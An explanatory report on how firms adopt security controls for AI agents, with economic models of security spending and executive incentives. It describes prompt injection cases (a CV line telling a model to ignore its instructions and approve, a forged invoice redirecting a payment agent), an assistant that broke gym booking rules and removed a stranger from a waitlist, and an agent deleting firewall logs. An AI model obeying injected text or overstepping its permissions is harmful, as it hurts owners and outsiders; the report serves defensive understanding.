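# How firms and governments adopt security measures for AI systems, and the incentives of executives and security officers

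## AI systems, their security controls and the people who decide on them

Security for an AI system means keeping outsiders from stealing, corrupting or misusing it, and limiting the damage when the system goes wrong on its own. Every organisation that builds or uses AI decides, on purpose or by default, how much to spend on security, which protections to apply and how much delay to accept. The people who make these decisions do not bear all of the consequences. If a firm rushes out a badly protected AI service and medical records leak, the people whose records leak are harmed by a decision they had no part in. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person making the decision. Whether market incentives are enough or governments have to regulate depends a good deal on how large these externalities are, and also on whether customers, insurers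 and officials can tell a well-protected system from a badly protected one.

AI agents raise these questions most sharply. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools such as files, databases, email or code, with little step-by-step human direction. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how a typical agent runs. When an event occurs, such as the arrival of an email, the software around the model gathers whatever seems relevant (earlier messages, saved preferences, descriptions of the available tools) and passes it to the model as text. The model outputs a request to use a tool. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and passes the longer text back to the model for its next request. This loop continues until the model's output marks the task as complete or the agent reaches a limit on steps.

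The model never accesses a file or bank account directly. Ordinary software does that at the model's request, and that software can block requests. But most security problems arise because everything the model reads ends up in one stream of text, no matter who wrote it.

### What needs protecting

An attacker could copy the model itself or plant corrupted training examples. The data around the model is often worth more to an attacker, since an agent may hold users' requests, company documents and the secret keys that programs use to log in to other programs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, points out that having so much sensitive material in one place makes agents attractive targets. An attacker who can steer an agent can also use its accounts and tools, for example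 to send email.

The last group is people outside the organisation. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the gym's rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. No attack was involved. The case is a small, clear example of an externality, because the user got the class and the harm fell on a stranger.

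### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in material an AI system reads, and the system follows them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter's software sends a model instructions to score a CV, followed by the CV itself. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV instructing the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may well do so.

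Security staff already know a similar attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers learned to prevent this by marking user input so that the database could never treat it as a command. They can't do the same inside a language model, which only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far. Training a model to favour its owner's instructions, or labelling outside text as data, makes attacks harder, but David C thinks neither may ever prevent them completely. He suggests thinking of the model as a deputy with real authority whom anyone can talk into misusing it. The worst case is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

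*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several American universities, among others, proposes treating the model as an untrusted component and having separate software check every action it requests against a policy set by the user, an administrator or the developer. The policy has to change with the task, but nothing the agent reads from outside should be able to loosen it. Making models harder to fool still helps, but safety should not depend on that alone. Checking actions also works the same way whether a bad request came from an attacker, a mistake or a model pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

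### How agents reach tools

Connecting an AI system to each new data source used to take custom programming. In November 2024 the AI developer Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for such connections (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). An MCP server is a service that offers tools or data to AI agents through this protocol. Accounting software, a calendar or a code repository might come with one.

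Many of these connections rely on OAuth, a standard way to give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, uses the example of someone who wants a printing service to print photos stored on another site. If she gave the printing service her password, it would have access to her whole account until she changed the password. With OAuth, she logs in to a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. The server then issues the printing service a token, which is a string of characters that stands for particular permissions and expires after a set time.

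An agent gets its access in much the same way. It contacts a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which refuses the request and tells it where to get a token. Once the user approves, the agent returns with a token that the server must check. These steps apply only if the server's developer included them, because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July 2026 text of the access rules, makes authorization optional. The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) also lists principles such as asking users before an agent runs a tool, but says that the protocol cannot enforce them and leaves that to whoever builds the application.

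None of this helps with tools the organisation doesn't know about. Shadow AI means AI tools that employees use without the organisation's approval or knowledge, such as a personal chatbot account into which someone pastes a contract. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* reports that the NCSC advises organisations to reduce shadow AI rather than try to eliminate it, since no firm can block every AI tool, and to make it easy for staff to talk about the tools they want.

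### A hypothetical payment agent

A hypothetical firm with 400 employees sells catering equipment. Suppliers email it 1,200 invoices a month. Three clerks compare each invoice with the order and enter a payment, and suppliers typically wait twelve days for their money. The firm buys an AI agent that reads the invoice mailbox, looks up orders and suppliers' bank details through the accounting system's MCP server, and prepares payments on the bank's website. The wait falls to two days, and two of the clerks can move to other work.

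Then an email arrives that seems to come from a regular supplier. The attached invoice includes a notice that the supplier has changed banks and an instruction to update its record. If the agent follows the instruction and has permission both to edit supplier records and to release payments, the next €60,000 goes to a stranger. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the power to approve payments.

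### The main agent-level controls

An agent-level control is a protection applied to an individual agent. Six appear repeatedly in the guidance, and each would change the €60,000 case in a different way.

**Giving the agent its own identity** means giving it its own account and keys instead of a clerk's login. The firm can then see which actions were the agent's, and can cancel the agent's access without locking out the clerk. It is also harder for an attacker to pose as the agent by stealing a key that several programs share. Setting this up mostly takes engineering time. In announcing the July version of the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that developers spend more of their integration time on authorization than on anything else. The rules for agent identity are also unsettled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher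 and colleagues (2026) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) were still asking the public what information an agent's identity should contain and how to tie an agent's actions to the human who authorized them.

**Least privilege** means giving a person or agent only the access that its task requires. If the payment agent can read bank details but not edit them, the attack with the forged invoice fails. But it is hard to know an agent's task in advance. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions once, whereas an agent does whatever the user asks next. Booth and colleagues also list this as an open question. MCP partly addresses it by starting the agent with few permissions. When a server refuses a request, it specifies the extra permission needed, and the user can grant it, although each request for permission interrupts the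 user.

David C passes on a stricter suggestion from an online exchange, that a model reading someone's text should have no more access than that person has. Suppliers cannot see the firm's accounts, so an agent reading their emails could not either, and the firm would have to split the job. One agent would extract the invoice number and the amount from the email, and ordinary software would do the comparison. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, noted that the proposer admitted the rule would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

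**Isolated execution.** The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment from which it can reach only listed files, programs and network addresses. This contains the damage if the agent misbehaves, but it doesn't prevent misuse of the access the sandbox allows. The payment agent has to reach the bank, and the forged payment would go through the same connection as the real ones. Pirch and colleagues observe that developers who put security first in designing an agent tend to offer fewer features and accept some loss of flexibility. Others put a sandbox around an existing agent because adding security to a finished product is hard.

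**Human approval.** The software holds certain actions until a person agrees. This suits payments well, since they are hard to reverse. It also has the most visible drawback, which is the staff time it takes. If a clerk spends two minutes approving each of the 1,200 invoices, that takes 40 hours a month, and by the second week the clerk is probably clicking without reading. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists misunderstood permission requests among the standard ways security fails. The firm might do better to hold only large payments and changed bank details, say 90 cases a month, and have the clerk phone the supplier on a number already on file. At ten minutes each, the calls would take 15 hours a month, and one would have caught the forgery. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions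 need approval.

**Logging and monitoring.** Logs record what the agent read, which tools it used and what came back. They prevent little by themselves, but they let staff notice an attack in progress and reconstruct it later. An attacker usually needs several tries, so David C recommends watching for failed tool requests. Agents produce long, repetitive records that take up storage and staff attention, and an attacker who works through a trusted agent leaves entries that look legitimate. The agent also must not be able to edit its own logs. In one of the five countries' scenarios, an agent that installs software updates deletes firewall records because an insider added that request to a routine instruction.

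**A means to stop the agent.** The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asked organisations in July to have ways to interrupt or halt agents where necessary. Someone has to be able to cancel the agent's access tokens and freeze its unfinished work at any hour. Stopping the agent limits how many bad payments go out but doesn't recover those already sent. The firm also has to keep clerks available to pay suppliers while the agent is off, which costs money even if the agent is never stopped.

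### Many points, many owners

Older corporate security relied heavily on one barrier at the edge of the network. This approach suits agents poorly because their work consists of crossing that barrier. Agents are instead protected by distributed controls, which sit at many points (agents, tool servers, suppliers, and the gateways through which tool requests pass) and have different owners. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, lists the parties to an ordinary MCP connection: a user, the application that hosts the agent, one or more connectors inside it, the MCP servers, the servers that issue tokens, and the databases and services behind them. Several of these may belong to different companies.

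A good argument for using several controls in a row is that if one fails, the others may still prevent a loss. Tabata also stresses that the underlying methods are old and that many large firms already apply them to their human users.

But each owner sees only part of the system. In the catering firm's case, the email provider filters the mail, the agent's maker decides how the model treats attachments, the accounting company runs the MCP server, the firm's IT staff set the permissions and the bank checks the payment. All five can do their jobs properly without anyone asking whether changed bank details in an email can end up in a payment without a human seeing them. Responsibility is also hard to assign after an error. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a case in which several agents, each with a narrow role, approve a payment together, and scattered logs make it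 hard to tell which of them caused the error. In their guidance, they divide the work among developers, vendors and operators, and tell organisations to write down who owns the risk.

### Four stages of adoption

"We have controls on our AI agents" can mean at least four things.

1. The firm has a written policy. In the example, a document forbids payment to a changed bank account without a clerk's approval.
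2. The firm has bought a tool, such as a gateway that can hold payments for approval.
3. Someone has switched the tool on, so that the agent's payment requests really pass through it and the gateway blocks them instead of merely recording them.
4. Someone has shown that the tool works, for instance by emailing a harmless fake invoice with new bank details and watching the gateway hold the payment.

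A firm can stall at any of these stages. A gateway may cover the payment tool but miss a second route that IT added later. A system may check permissions only when the agent starts up, which leaves the control on but only partly effective. Results from the fourth stage also go out of date, because a test covers the agent only as it was at the time.

Reported adoption is the share of organisations that say they have a control. Measured adoption is the share of running systems in which an outside observer finds the control working. The two can differ widely because a respondent at stage one can honestly report having the control.

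### Who decides, who pays and who loses

The board of directors decides how much risk the firm will accept and approves large budgets. The chief executive sets deadlines and priorities, and decides when departments disagree about whether to launch or wait. The chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for the organisation's information security, recommends controls, picks tools and runs the monitoring. The CISO's power to forbid something varies from firm to firm. Compliance staff check and document that the organisation meets laws, contracts and standards, so they decide what counts as proof, and policy documents are much easier to file than test results. Business units choose which tasks to give to agents and request the permissions. Suppliers make many decisions before any of these people do, including the default settings, which logs a customer can see and whether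 there is a stop function.

In the catering firm, the head of finance gains most from speed, because the saved wages show up in the finance department's accounts within a quarter. The chief executive can report the savings to the board, the agent's maker gets a sale, and honest suppliers get paid ten days sooner.

Different departments bear the burden of different controls. IT and security pay for identity, isolation and logging from their budgets. Least privilege requires IT staff to spend hours sorting out permissions, and it removes some of the features the finance department paid for. Approval takes clerks' time, and a stop button is usable only if the firm keeps clerks who still know how to do the work by hand. The head of finance therefore has reason to resist least privilege, approval and the stop button, because they reduce the savings from the AI system. The CISO wants these three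 controls and gets none of those savings.

If the €60,000 is stolen, the firm bears the loss unless the bank recovers the money or an insurer or the agent's maker covers it. The CISO may be blamed for a permission that finance requested, whether or not the CISO is legally liable. The real supplier, still unpaid, may have to borrow to pay its staff. If the agent also disclosed other suppliers' bank details, those companies face further forged invoices, even though they never dealt with the agent or agreed to its use.

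## Economic models of how much a firm will spend on security

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses do. Economists have since built models of those incentives. A typical model calculates how much protection a firm would buy if it considered only its own costs and losses, then compares that with the amount that would be best if other people's losses counted too. In the catering firm's case, those other people include the unpaid supplier.

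### The Gordon-Loeb model

The best-known model comes from two professors at the University of Maryland. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, describe a firm with one set of information to protect, such as a customer list. With the firm's present protection, an attack succeeds with probability v. A successful attack costs the firm L. (Gordon and Loeb fold into L the chance that an attack comes at all. The example below assumes that one certainly will.) If the firm spends a further amount z on security, the probability of a breach falls to

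S(z, v) = v / (az + 1)^b

The numbers a and b measure how effectively spending reduces the risk. Each additional euro reduces it by less than the one before, and no amount of spending brings it to zero.

Suppose v is 0.2, L is €5 million, a is 0.00001 and b is 1. If the firm spends nothing more, its expected loss (the loss multiplied by its probability) is €1 million. The first €100,000 of spending halves the breach probability to 10%, which saves €500,000 in expected losses. Another €100,000 lowers the probability to 6.7% and saves about €167,000. A third €100,000 would save only about €83,000, so the firm should stop before spending all of it.

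The exact stopping point is where one more euro of spending saves exactly one euro of expected loss. With b = 1, that condition is

avL / (az + 1)² = 1, so z = (√(avL) − 1) / a

Here avL is 10, and the firm spends about €216,000, which lowers its breach probability to 6.3%. It accepts that remaining risk of losing €5 million because reducing it further would cost more than it would save.

In this example the firm spends 21.6% of its original expected loss. With b = 1 the share can never exceed 25%. Higher values of b allow a larger share, but Gordon and Loeb prove that for the two families of functions they study it always stays below 1/e, or about 37%, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. Two mathematicians, Lelarge and Baryshnikov, later extended the result to many other functions, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, while Willemson and Hausken showed that it does not always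 hold. The 37% is a ceiling, and the best amount is often much lower. It can even be zero. With the values of a and b used here, a firm whose expected loss is below €100,000 should buy no additional protection at all. (Very cheap controls, like the catering firm's phone calls to suppliers, correspond to a larger a and pay off sooner.)

### Adding the harm to outsiders

If the same breach would also cost people outside the firm €15 million, the firm would still spend the same amount, because it bears none of that loss. The best amount for everyone together, found by replacing L with the full €20 million, is about €532,000. Spending that much lowers the breach probability to 3.2%, half the probability at the firm's chosen spending.

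The additional €316,000 would reduce outsiders' expected losses by about €474,000 but the firm's own by only €158,000, so a self-interested firm won't spend it. At the level of spending the firm chooses, one more euro would reduce its own expected losses by one euro and outsiders' by three.

*Information Security Economics* repeats an everyday example that the economist Hal Varian gave in 2000. A computer owner might well pay $20 to stop a virus from wiping her own hard disk, but she is less likely to pay it to stop the virus from using her machine to attack a wealthy corporation's website.

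Even the socially best amount of security spending leaves some risk of a breach, so a breach alone doesn't prove that a firm spent too little. Judging that requires knowing the harm a breach would cause outside the firm and the effect of further spending on the risk, both of which are hard to estimate for AI agents.

### Where AI agents fit the model badly

Gordon and Loeb assume that security spending can reduce only the chance that an attack succeeds. With prompt injection, that may be the hardest thing to reduce. Many agent-level controls reduce the size of the loss instead. Least privilege, for instance, leaves the model as easy to fool as before but greatly limits what it can do when fooled.

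The firm also creates much of its own risk when it decides what to let the agent do. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defence. Choi assumes that the most valuable uses of more capable AI require wider access to data and more authority to act, unless the firm has good ways to limit them. A breach then does more damage when the AI is more capable. In businesses where breaches are very costly, an improvement in AI can lead a careful firm to deploy less of it.

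Choi illustrates this with four industries, using an index of deployment on which each would choose 4.00 if breaches cost nothing. A financial firm that counts its own breach losses chooses 1.84. If outsiders lose as much as the firm does, a regulator who can limit deployment but can't control the firm's security spending would choose 0.26. For retail, where Choi assumes much less harm to outsiders, the corresponding figures are 2.62 and 2.26. These numbers are illustrative, because Choi took the industries' relative breach costs from an IBM report but had no data on how much authority companies actually give to AI. More generally, a firm can limit deployment to reduce its own losses and still deploy too much once outsiders' losses are counted.

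In the same model, firms also have a selfish reason to buy some controls. Least privilege and containment reduce the damage from a breach, which lets the firm use AI more widely. A chief executive who wants more automation might therefore pay for them even if no law requires it. But Choi also finds that a sensible firm may leave part of the problem unsolved for years, because redesigning its access rules gets more expensive the further it goes.

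Another difficulty is that Gordon and Loeb study a single period with one fixed threat, while real attackers choose their targets and come back. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) drops the assumption of constant conditions and models attacks that arrive in bursts. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the attacker reacts to what the defender does. Depending on costs, the defender does best by spending nothing more, by spending enough on finding and repairing flaws to deter the attack, or by spending some amount even though attacks continue. Responding better to break-ins can improve the outcome even when they are just as frequent, which is a reasonable argument for paying for logs and a stop button.

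Gordon and Loeb acknowledge several other limits. Nobody has a simple way to estimate v or the chance of an attack. Their model leaves out catastrophic losses and cases where one purchase protects several sets of information with related risks. AI agents often create such cases, because one agent may have access to the mailbox, the accounts and the bank, and thousands of firms may run the same underlying model. Gordon and Loeb also leave out conflicts between senior managers and the CISO, who may have private reasons to spend more or less than the firm should.

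In the paper's second family of functions, highly vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm does better to spend nothing more on it. With a = 0.00001 and L = 400,000, additional spending pays only if the vulnerability v is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. If agents that read strangers' emails are above that range, spending more to make them resist attacks wastes money, and the firm should restrict their access or not deploy them.

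### When one firm's security depends on another's

The models so far treat each firm in isolation, but AI agents exchange messages, and firms share tool servers and suppliers. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) study cases where an unprotected firm endangers the firms it deals with. Their main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags it checks in, but nearly all airlines load transferred bags without screening them again. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag checked in at Malta and transferred through Frankfurt.

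Take two firms whose agents exchange invoices. Protection costs each of them €170,000 and fully prevents direct attacks. Without it, a firm has a 0.2 probability of a direct breach. If the other firm is unprotected, there is also a 0.3 probability of harm arriving from there, and the firm's own protection does nothing to stop it. A breach costs €1 million, and a second breach adds no further damage. The expected costs, in thousands of euros, are:

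| | Firm B invests | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A invests** | A: 170, B: 170 | A: 470, B: 200 |
| **Firm A does not** | A: 200, B: 470 | A: 440, B: 440 |

In thousands, the 470 is the 170 cost of protection plus an expected loss of 300, from a 0.3 chance of losing a million. The 440 is the expected loss of 200 from a direct breach plus 240 for harm from the other firm. The 240 is an expected loss of 300 multiplied by the 0.8 chance that no direct breach has already happened.

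If both firms invest, each pays 170, and dropping the protection would raise a firm's cost to 200. If neither invests, each pays 440, and investing alone would raise a firm's cost to 470. Each outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing its own decision while the other's stays the same. Both firms would much rather pay 170, but they can be stuck at 440 because neither gains by investing alone.

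Having an unprotected partner reduces the value of protection to a firm from €200,000 to €140,000, because there is a 0.3 chance that the loss will happen anyway. If protection costs between those two amounts, two outcomes are stable, one in which both firms protect themselves and one in which neither does.

More connections can weaken a firm's incentive to invest. In Kunreuther and Heal's version for computer networks, one infected machine can infect all the others, and the risk of infection from a neighbour can't exceed the direct risk, so the 0.3 in the example becomes 0.2. With two firms, one would invest when the other doesn't if protection cost less than €160,000. With ten, the threshold for investing when no other firm does falls to about €27,000, and it approaches zero as the number of firms grows.

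How much outside help the firms need depends on the cost of protection. At €170,000, a believable promise may be enough, because each firm wants to invest once it expects the other to. An industry association could arrange such promises, or a large firm could refuse to connect with unprotected ones. A fine of slightly more than €30,000 would also lead both firms to invest, so neither would have to pay it. If protection costs €250,000, each firm would prefer to go without even when the other invests, although both would be better off if both invested. Neither would then keep a promise to invest, so getting them to do so would take a larger fine, a subsidy or an enforceable rule.

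If each firm had to pay for the harm it passes on, both would have a reason to invest in security whenever it costs less than €500,000. Kunreuther and Heal doubt that this works well in practice, because investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the Pan Am bag. Harm passed on by AI agents could also be hard to trace if their logs are scattered.

Kunreuther and Heal's model assumes that firms can't protect themselves against harm that arrives through a partner, but a firm with an AI agent often can, by having separate software check every payment no matter whose message prompted it. If the €170,000 also bought that protection, investing alone would cost €170,000 instead of €470,000, and each firm would invest whatever the other did. El Al had already taken this approach by screening transferred bags, and is the only airline that Kunreuther and Heal mention as doing so. The trap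 is more serious where a firm can't check what it receives, for instance when its supplier runs the tool server and keeps the logs.

### Security that buyers cannot see

A large customer can refuse to deal with insecure firms only if it can recognize them. Moore (2024), in *Security Economics*, a guide published with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the problem with the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. A town has 20 similar cars for sale, ten good ones worth $2,000 each and ten bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell which are which, so they might offer the average, $1,500, but the owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Once buyers realize that only bad cars are left, the price falls to $1,000.

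Software buyers are in a similar position. They can compare prices and try out features, but they can't easily check a claim that a product is secure, so they won't pay extra for it, and developers put their effort into what buyers can see. Moore adds that good security is very hard to demonstrate, although a breach readily confirms poor security. For example, two agent vendors can make the same claim about their approval steps in a brochure, even if only one of them tests its step every week.

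The comparison with cars is imperfect because the owner of a bad car knows that it is bad, while sellers of security may not know the quality of what they sell. *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on the Financial Cryptography blog, contends that they are as ignorant as their customers. It cites a Forrester study, commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA, in which nearly all the companies rated their controls as equally effective even though the number and cost of their incidents varied widely.

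The remedy depends on whether sellers know how good their products are. A seller who knows that its product is good can offer a guarantee that the seller of a bad product couldn't afford. If neither the seller nor the buyer knows, a guarantee is only a guess, and someone has to develop better tests first. AI agents are probably closer to the second case, at least for prompt injection, because test results go out of date so quickly.

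### Firms that cannot pay, and the race to release

Making firms liable for outsiders' losses can solve the Gordon-Loeb problem only if the firms have enough money to pay for those losses. Suppose a start-up worth €2 million deploys an agent that could cause €20 million of harm. Its owners compare the cost of security with the €2 million they could lose, not the full €20 million, and with the same values of v, a and b they spend €100,000. The breach probability stays at 10%, about three times the socially best level. Doubling the damages a court could award wouldn't change their spending, because the start-up couldn't pay them.

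*Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* (Dourado 2012) quotes a related point that the legal scholars Doug Lichtman and Eric Posner made about internet providers. On the conventional view, they wrote, the law does not need to hold a third party responsible if the people who cause harm are easy to identify, have enough assets to pay for it and can shift responsibility by contract. A small agent developer may lack the assets, which strengthens the case for placing some liability on a richer company that could have prevented the harm, or for requiring the developer to carry insurance. This reasoning applies much less to a large bank or software company, which has substantial assets.

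Competition can also reduce security spending. Some products become more valuable as more people use them, so an early lead can turn into lasting dominance. Moore describes how this rewards firms that release quickly and leave security until later, using Microsoft as the example. Windows was quite insecure until well after it dominated the market. Microsoft later invested heavily in security for Windows Vista, which was late and over budget and still had significant problems.

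Anderson's retrospective, also titled *Security Economics*, attributes the insecurity of Windows to Microsoft's need to attract software developers, who choose a platform as much as users do. Careless engineering had little to do with it. A platform for AI agents has a similar reason to make things easy for developers, which might help explain why the Model Context Protocol leaves authorization optional, although some tool servers may not need it.

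Choi's main calculations leave out rivals, but a footnote raises the possibility that competition would lead firms to adopt AI they would otherwise reject. The financial firm in his example is worth 1.76 with an older system and 1.69 with a more capable one, so without competition it keeps the older one. The difference is small enough that if the firm would lose even a few customers to a faster rival, it would upgrade and accept the greater exposure to breaches. Competition could instead encourage security if customers could see which firm was safer, but like buyers of used cars, they may be unable to judge this.

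### The case that markets already cope

All these arguments involve externalities, and Moore holds that a market failure justifies regulation. Dourado, in a working paper for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, thinks policy analysts infer market failure from externalities much too quickly. By his definition, a market has failed only if people are missing a trade that would leave at least one person better off and nobody worse off, so harm to an outsider isn't enough to show a failure.

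Dourado argues that some harm is worth tolerating. If an action earns one person $10 and costs another $5, banning it leaves the two $5 poorer overall. The Gordon-Loeb calculation supports him, since even a firm that spends the socially best amount in the example keeps a 3.2% risk. It may also be cheaper for someone other than the firm to prevent the harm. During the 2008 war in Georgia, attackers flooded a Georgian newspaper's website with traffic from infected computers. The newspaper moved to a blogging service on Google's much sturdier machines. Dourado considers this far cheaper than training computer owners everywhere to avoid infection. In the forged invoice case, the bank might be able to stop the theft most cheaply.

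People can also bargain. Dourado relies on the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that if rights are clear and bargaining costs are low, the parties will find the efficient solution themselves. If a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's crops and a fence would cost less than the damage, one of them will pay for the fence, whether or not the law makes the rancher liable. Economists once used beekeepers and apple growers as a textbook example of market failure, until an economist talked to some of them and found that growers routinely paid for pollination. In security, a customer can choose a provider that promises to report breaches, and the payment card industry requires firms that process cards to meet its security standard.

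When too many people are involved to bargain with each other, a business that deals with all of them may weigh their interests instead. A bar owner decides whether to allow smoking and loses customers if the decision is wrong. An internet provider similarly decides whether to disconnect infected computers, weighing the annoyance to other customers against the cost of support calls. Security staff at different providers use personal contacts to ask each other to deal with abuse, and a provider that ignores these requests can expect trouble from the others. Dourado worries that lawsuits would damage this cheap and flexible system.

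Dourado's most technical argument is about when firms stop spending. Suppose there is only one useful control. It costs €200,000 and reduces the breach probability from 20% to 5%, which saves the firm €750,000 in expected losses, so the firm buys it. Outsiders still face a 5% chance of losing €15 million, but since no other worthwhile control exists, a law that made the firm spend more would help no one. Economists call the benefit to outsiders inframarginal because the firm already provides all of it by acting in its own interest. Dourado thinks much of the worry about critical infrastructure may concern cases like this. Owners would lose enormous sums in a serious attack, and he found few specific examples of worthwhile precautions they were neglecting.

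Regulation also has costs. He expects that firms would relabel existing staff as security personnel if the government subsidized security spending. A mandate might require controls that cost more than they are worth, and compliance would burden small firms most. Some customers with little to hide are content with a cheaper, less secure service. He therefore argues that those who want to intervene should have to show both an actual market failure and a rule likely to do more good than harm.

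These are serious arguments, but they don't all apply equally well to AI agents. Bargaining and reputation work best when the victims are customers, and the supplier in the catering example is not a customer. A bar owner deals with both smokers and non-smokers, but many victims of a breach never deal with the firm that caused it. The internet providers' informal system depends on repeated contact between people who know each other, while an agent may use a tool server run by a stranger. Dourado argues that customers who can't inspect a firm's security can enforce a written promise in court, but they first have to find out that the firm broke it.

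Dourado's evidence is also weaker than his theory. He cites surveys in which executives called security a priority or reported larger budgets, but a firm can raise its budget every year and still spend too little. A more relevant study, by Kevin Soo Hoo in 2000, found a lower return on additional security spending than on other technology, which suggests that firms were spending too much. But the study long predates AI agents, and a return that counts only the firm's own savings would leave out the benefit to everyone else.

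### Evidence that would decide between them

The disagreement is largely about whether more spending would still benefit outsiders once a firm has bought all the protection it wants for itself. In the smooth Gordon-Loeb curve, another euro at that point saves outsiders three euros, while in the example with a single control it saves them nothing. Researchers could test which is closer to the truth by identifying agent-level controls that demonstrably work and cost less than the total harm they prevent, then checking whether firms use them. Finding many unused controls of this kind would meet Dourado's demand for specific neglected precautions. If firms already use nearly all of them, a mandate would add little.

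It would also help to know how much of the harm firms end up paying for. Farrow and Szanton (2016), in *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, used legal cases to estimate harm to outsiders and how much of it the legal system makes firms pay for. For AI agents, researchers would need incident records that separate the firm's losses from those of customers and third parties, including losses that never led to a lawsuit. They would also need to compare the harm with the firm's assets. If firms pay for most of the harm, the gap between €216,000 and €532,000 largely disappears.

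Better evidence would come from cases where the rules differ but the technology is similar. Moore gives an example from retail banking. American banks had to refund customers for disputed card transactions, while British banks could often blame the customer for being careless with a PIN. Britain had more fraud per person, even though its banks could have used much the same technology. This supports the view that whoever pays for the harm will work harder to prevent it. But the example compares only two countries, which could have differed in other ways, such as the number of criminals or how people used their cards.

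A comparable study of AI agents would follow similar firms before and after a change in who pays for losses, and measure both the controls running on their systems and the harm to outsiders. It would also have to count the costs of delays, lost features and compliance work. A rule that cut breaches but cost more than it saved would support Dourado's argument, even if the original market failure was real. Researchers could also give buyers credible test results and see whether safer agents then sell for more. If they do, independent testing might be enough to protect buyers, but not outsiders whose losses the buyers ignore.

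## Pay, blame and legal liability of chief executives and security officers

Gordon and Loeb's model treats a firm as a single decision-maker with a single financial interest. In practice, a few people decide on the owners' behalf, and each has a salary and a career to protect. Economists call this an agency problem, because the people deciding don't gain and lose the same things as the owners. It can lead a firm to choose the wrong amount of security even when no outsider would be harmed.

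### What each person would choose for the payment agent

Suppose the catering firm's payment agent will save €8,000 a month. It is ready in December, but limiting its permissions and arranging phone checks on changed bank details will take until February. If the agent runs without these protections for two months, there is a 20% chance that forged invoices get through and cost the firm €150,000. Starting early would save €16,000 but add €30,000 in expected losses, so the firm should wait.

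The board has promised the chief executive a €20,000 bonus if the agent is running by the end of the year. If a theft follows, the board will withhold next year's bonus, also €20,000. Launching early, in December, earns the chief executive €20,000 and carries an expected loss of €4,000, so even a careful and well-informed chief executive would do it.

The CISO is likely to make the opposite mistake. By February, with the controls in place, the chance of a theft is perhaps 1% a year. The expected loss of €1,500 is far smaller than the annual savings of €96,000, so the firm should launch. But the CISO gets none of the savings. If a theft would give the CISO a 50% chance of losing the job, and losing it would cost €100,000, launching has an expected personal cost of €500 and no benefit, so asking for one more review is safer for the CISO. A bonus of more than €500 for each safe launch would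 change the CISO's mind.

Compliance staff answer to auditors, so they have reason to prefer the control that leaves the best records. Against payment fraud, for example, they would favor having a clerk approve every payment, even though phoning suppliers in the riskiest cases would take less time and probably stop more fraud.

These figures are invented, and many people do careful work without being rewarded for it. Whether the pattern is realistic depends on how boards and courts treat executives.

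### How boards reward and punish

Shareholders have sued chief executives and companies over disappointing AI results. In April 2026 a shareholder sued Adobe's former chief executive, Shantanu Narayen, and 13 other current and former directors and officers. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on the liability of directors and officers, reports that the complaint links Narayen's departure in March to a "failed AI strategy". It also reports that another shareholder sued Microsoft in June, alleging that the company had overstated its AI prospects and played down its difficulties. The claims in both suits are allegations, but the suits give chief executives good reason to fear falling behind on AI.

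Pay can also fall after a security failure, though often by little relative to the whole package. After serious intrusions into its systems, Microsoft announced in May 2024 that it would tie part of its senior leaders' pay to security goals. That October it disclosed that chief executive Satya Nadella's cash bonus was $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million, a cut he had requested. The cut equalled about 7% of his total pay for the year, which still rose 63%, to $79.1 million, mostly because of share awards.

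A broader study, *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021), similarly found that after successful attacks, firms tended to reduce chief executives' bonuses as a share of their pay and to strengthen risk management. So boards do respond to breaches, but a penalty after a breach may do little to offset a bonus for launching on time, especially if the executive expects to have left by then.

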